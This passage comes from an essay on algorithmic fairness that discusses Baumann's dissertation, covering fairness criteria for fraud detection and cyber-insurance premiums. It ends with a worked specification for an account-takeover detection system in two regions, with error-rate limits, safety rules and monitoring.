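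Their fairness test requires each country's error rate to be within two standard deviations of the average across countries. This is of little use with few groups, because with five or fewer, no rate can be more than two standard deviations from the average. A and B would therefore pass however large the gap between their error rates. They also consider turning away a genuine customer much worse than accepting a fraudster, while the account company takes the opposite view.

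Equal error rates alone would not have prevented some of the worst failures. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted poor families and minorities, with devastating financial consequences for those wrongly accused. In Australia, the "robodebt" system miscalculated benefit overpayments and issued demands for repayment, and equal error rates across groups would still have left people with debts they didn't owe.

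### Fair premiums for cyber insurance

If the company bought insurance against cyber losses, its insurer would need a fair way to set the premium. In a 2023 paper reprinted in the dissertation, Baumann and Loi ask which fairness criterion suits private insurance. They use D for the premium and Y for the customer's claims. They reject two of the three families of criteria.

Independence would require equal average premiums across groups. If one group has higher risks, the other would have to subsidize it, and low-risk customers could avoid paying the subsidy by not buying insurance. Separation would require equal average premiums across groups among people who later make the same claims. Baumann and Loi think it makes no sense to judge a premium by whether the customer later had an accident, because people buy insurance precisely because nobody knows who will have one.

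They defend sufficiency, which requires that

E[Y | D = d, group 1] = E[Y | D = d, group 2], for every premium d.

Customers who pay the same premium should get the same expected benefit. If men and women both pay €800 but men's expected claims are twice as high, women get half the expected benefit that men get.

Much of this argument applies to cyber insurance, where firms also buy protection voluntarily and can leave if they have to subsidise others. The case for charging by risk may even be stronger, because a firm can often reduce its risk by updating its software, whereas a person can't change their age. But the argument has three difficulties.

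The first is choosing the groups. Firms don't have a sex or an ethnicity, and it isn't obvious that charging small firms more than large ones wrongs anybody. An insurer would have to explain who bears the cost, such as the owners of small family businesses in a poor region. Sufficiency between firms also doesn't protect the customers whose money or data a thief takes, because they aren't parties to the contract.

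Cyber losses can also hit many firms at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. Their expected claims are €10,000 each whether or not their losses are independent. But if they all depend on the same cloud provider and fail together, the insurer needs enough money to pay €100 million at once. It could reasonably charge these firms more than firms with independent losses and the same expected claims, which would violate sufficiency as Baumann and Loi define it. A fair comparison would have to include the cost of keeping that money available.

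Finally, sufficiency is hard to test with so few claims. An insurer with 1,000 such firms would expect about 10 claims a year, which gives a margin of error of roughly 60% even if the claims are independent.

Their argument doesn't extend to account locks. An innocent customer gains nothing from being locked out, so equal precision in A and B doesn't compensate innocent customers in A for facing more lockouts. Insurance could even make this worse, because an insurer that pays only for thefts has the same reason as the company to favour more locks.

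### The complete specification

The company's earlier limits left it with one design, which used a different rule for each region and missed exactly 20% of takeovers. If a few more thieves had moved to B, that design would have exceeded the limit. Replacing most locks with the quick identity check gives the company more room.

The new rule requires a check in the app for every suspicious session scored 0.10 or higher and for a random tenth of those scored 0.02. The account locks only if the customer doesn't pass. Suppose the check stops every thief, but 5% of innocent customers fail it, for example because they have lost their phone.

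| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers stopped | 95.5% | 87.4% |
| Innocent customers who face a check | 44.9% | 31.4% |
| Innocent customers locked out | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The system would miss about 7% of takeovers overall. If a needless check does 0.25 units of harm and a wrongful lock adds 1, total harm falls from 395 units to about 279. The same rule is best whether a missed takeover is as bad as 4 wrongful locks or 10, so the company no longer has to choose between its two ratings.

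To keep missed takeovers below 20%, the check must stop at least 86% of the thieves who face it, or about 92% if all thieves move to B. The random checks help the company notice new attacks. They normally uncover two or three takeovers a month, but would uncover about 30 if thieves learned to keep all their scores at 0.02.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Suspicious login sessions of retail customers in A and B, about 2,000 a month. Thieves may know the password and imitate the customer's device, but don't have the customer's unlocked phone |
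| Fairness to innocent customers | Each quarter, the shares locked out in A and B differ by at most 3 percentage points. Over a year, the larger share is at most twice the smaller. For checks, the yearly ratio is at most 1.5 |
| Fairness to victims | Over a year, the shares of takeovers stopped in A and B differ by at most 10 points, including an estimate of unreported takeovers |
| Safety rules | Ordinary software blocks all payments from an account that is locked or awaiting a check. Without a passed check, no session can move more than €5,000 out of an account in a day |
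| Safety limit | Over a year, losses in the worst 0.1% of suspicious sessions average at most €5,000 |
| Reliability | The system misses at most 20% of takeovers in any month. Risk scores are available 99.9% of the time, with no outage longer than 15 minutes. During an outage, every suspicious session gets a check |
| Deferral | An employee reviews every lock within four hours, including at weekends, and takes urgent payments first. The AI assistant can't unlock an account unless the customer has passed a check |
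| Tests before release | Hired testers make 200 independent attempts to get past the check, and at most 9 succeed. The company measures error rates on at least 490 takeovers and 770 innocent sessions in each region |
| Monitoring | Each month, the company counts takeovers by region and in the random checks, and phones 100 randomly chosen customers who passed a check to ask whether the login was theirs |
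| Events that reopen the choice | A broken limit; eight or more takeovers in one month's random checks; a new way around the check; a retrained model or changed filter; a relevant change in the law; evidence that a missed takeover is as bad as fewer than 3 or more than 15 wrongful locks |
| Responsibility | A named executive approves the limits and the harm ratings, and reviews them at least once a year |
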